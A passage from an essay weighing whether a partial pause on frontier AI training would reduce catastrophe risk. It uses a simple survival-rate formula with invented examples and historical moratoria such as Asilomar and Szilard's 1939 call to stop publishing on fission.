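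Supporters of a partial slowdown can reply that time is exactly what they want. How much a slowdown helps depends on how soon a catastrophe would otherwise happen and how long safety research needs. If catastrophes would occur at random at an average rate of *r* a year, the chance of getting through *t* years without one is:

e^(−*rt*)

The table gives two invented examples.

| Catastrophes expected per year | Years needed for safety research | Chance of getting through | Chance if a leaky pause halves the rate |
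|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 0.0006% | 0.25% |
| 0.2 | 5 | 37% | 61% |

A leaky pause is therefore almost useless against a catastrophe that is likely within weeks, but it can help a great deal against one that would probably take several years to arrive. Most people who want a pause expect something closer to the second example. However, the formula assumes a constant rate, and better algorithms could make an illegal training run more dangerous in the fifth year than in the first.

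The effect of a pause also depends on which companies stop, and if only the careful ones do, the danger might not fall at all. The nine-in-ten reasoning doesn't account for this because a police department that obeys a ban doesn't make another department's searches more harmful.

People also have to use a pause well. Biologists used seven months in 1974 and 1975 to agree on containment rules that improved laboratory safety generally. The US government took three years to design a review process, then used it on about one project every two years.

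### Choosing the cases

It's easy to choose precedents to suit a conclusion. Scher and colleagues cite Asilomar as evidence that scientists may accept prohibitions on research. Aguirre, who also wants strict limits on AI, prefers the diplomacy that helped prevent nuclear war (Communications of the ACM, *AI Safety Connect Addresses a Key Concern at the U.N. General Assembly*).

An earlier episode in nuclear history could support a more pessimistic view. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues to stop publishing research on nuclear fission, in case Germany used it to build a bomb, but some refused. Aidinoff and Kaiser add that Soviet physicists noticed when American papers on fission became scarce, took this to confirm their suspicions, and pressed their government harder to take the subject seriously. A secretive pause on frontier training might similarly alert rivals that the leading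 companies had found something important.

Selective memory can make past restraint look rarer or more effective than it was. Maas points out that people remember dangerous weapons that exist and forget those that nobody built, even though governments abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they started or considered. Grace acknowledges that the actions around Asilomar may look effective partly because people picked them out afterwards as important. No count includes secret violations, so "everyone complied" can only mean that nobody is known to have cheated.

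Five past cases are too few to separate the effects of six features. The lack of profit might explain why scientists obeyed the 1974 moratorium, but so might its short duration, the small size of the field or the prestige of the people who asked for it. Four of the five cases come from biology, and American health agencies were involved in several of them, so they aren't really independent. A fairer test would list every serious call for a moratorium, including failures like Szilard's, and then count how many held.
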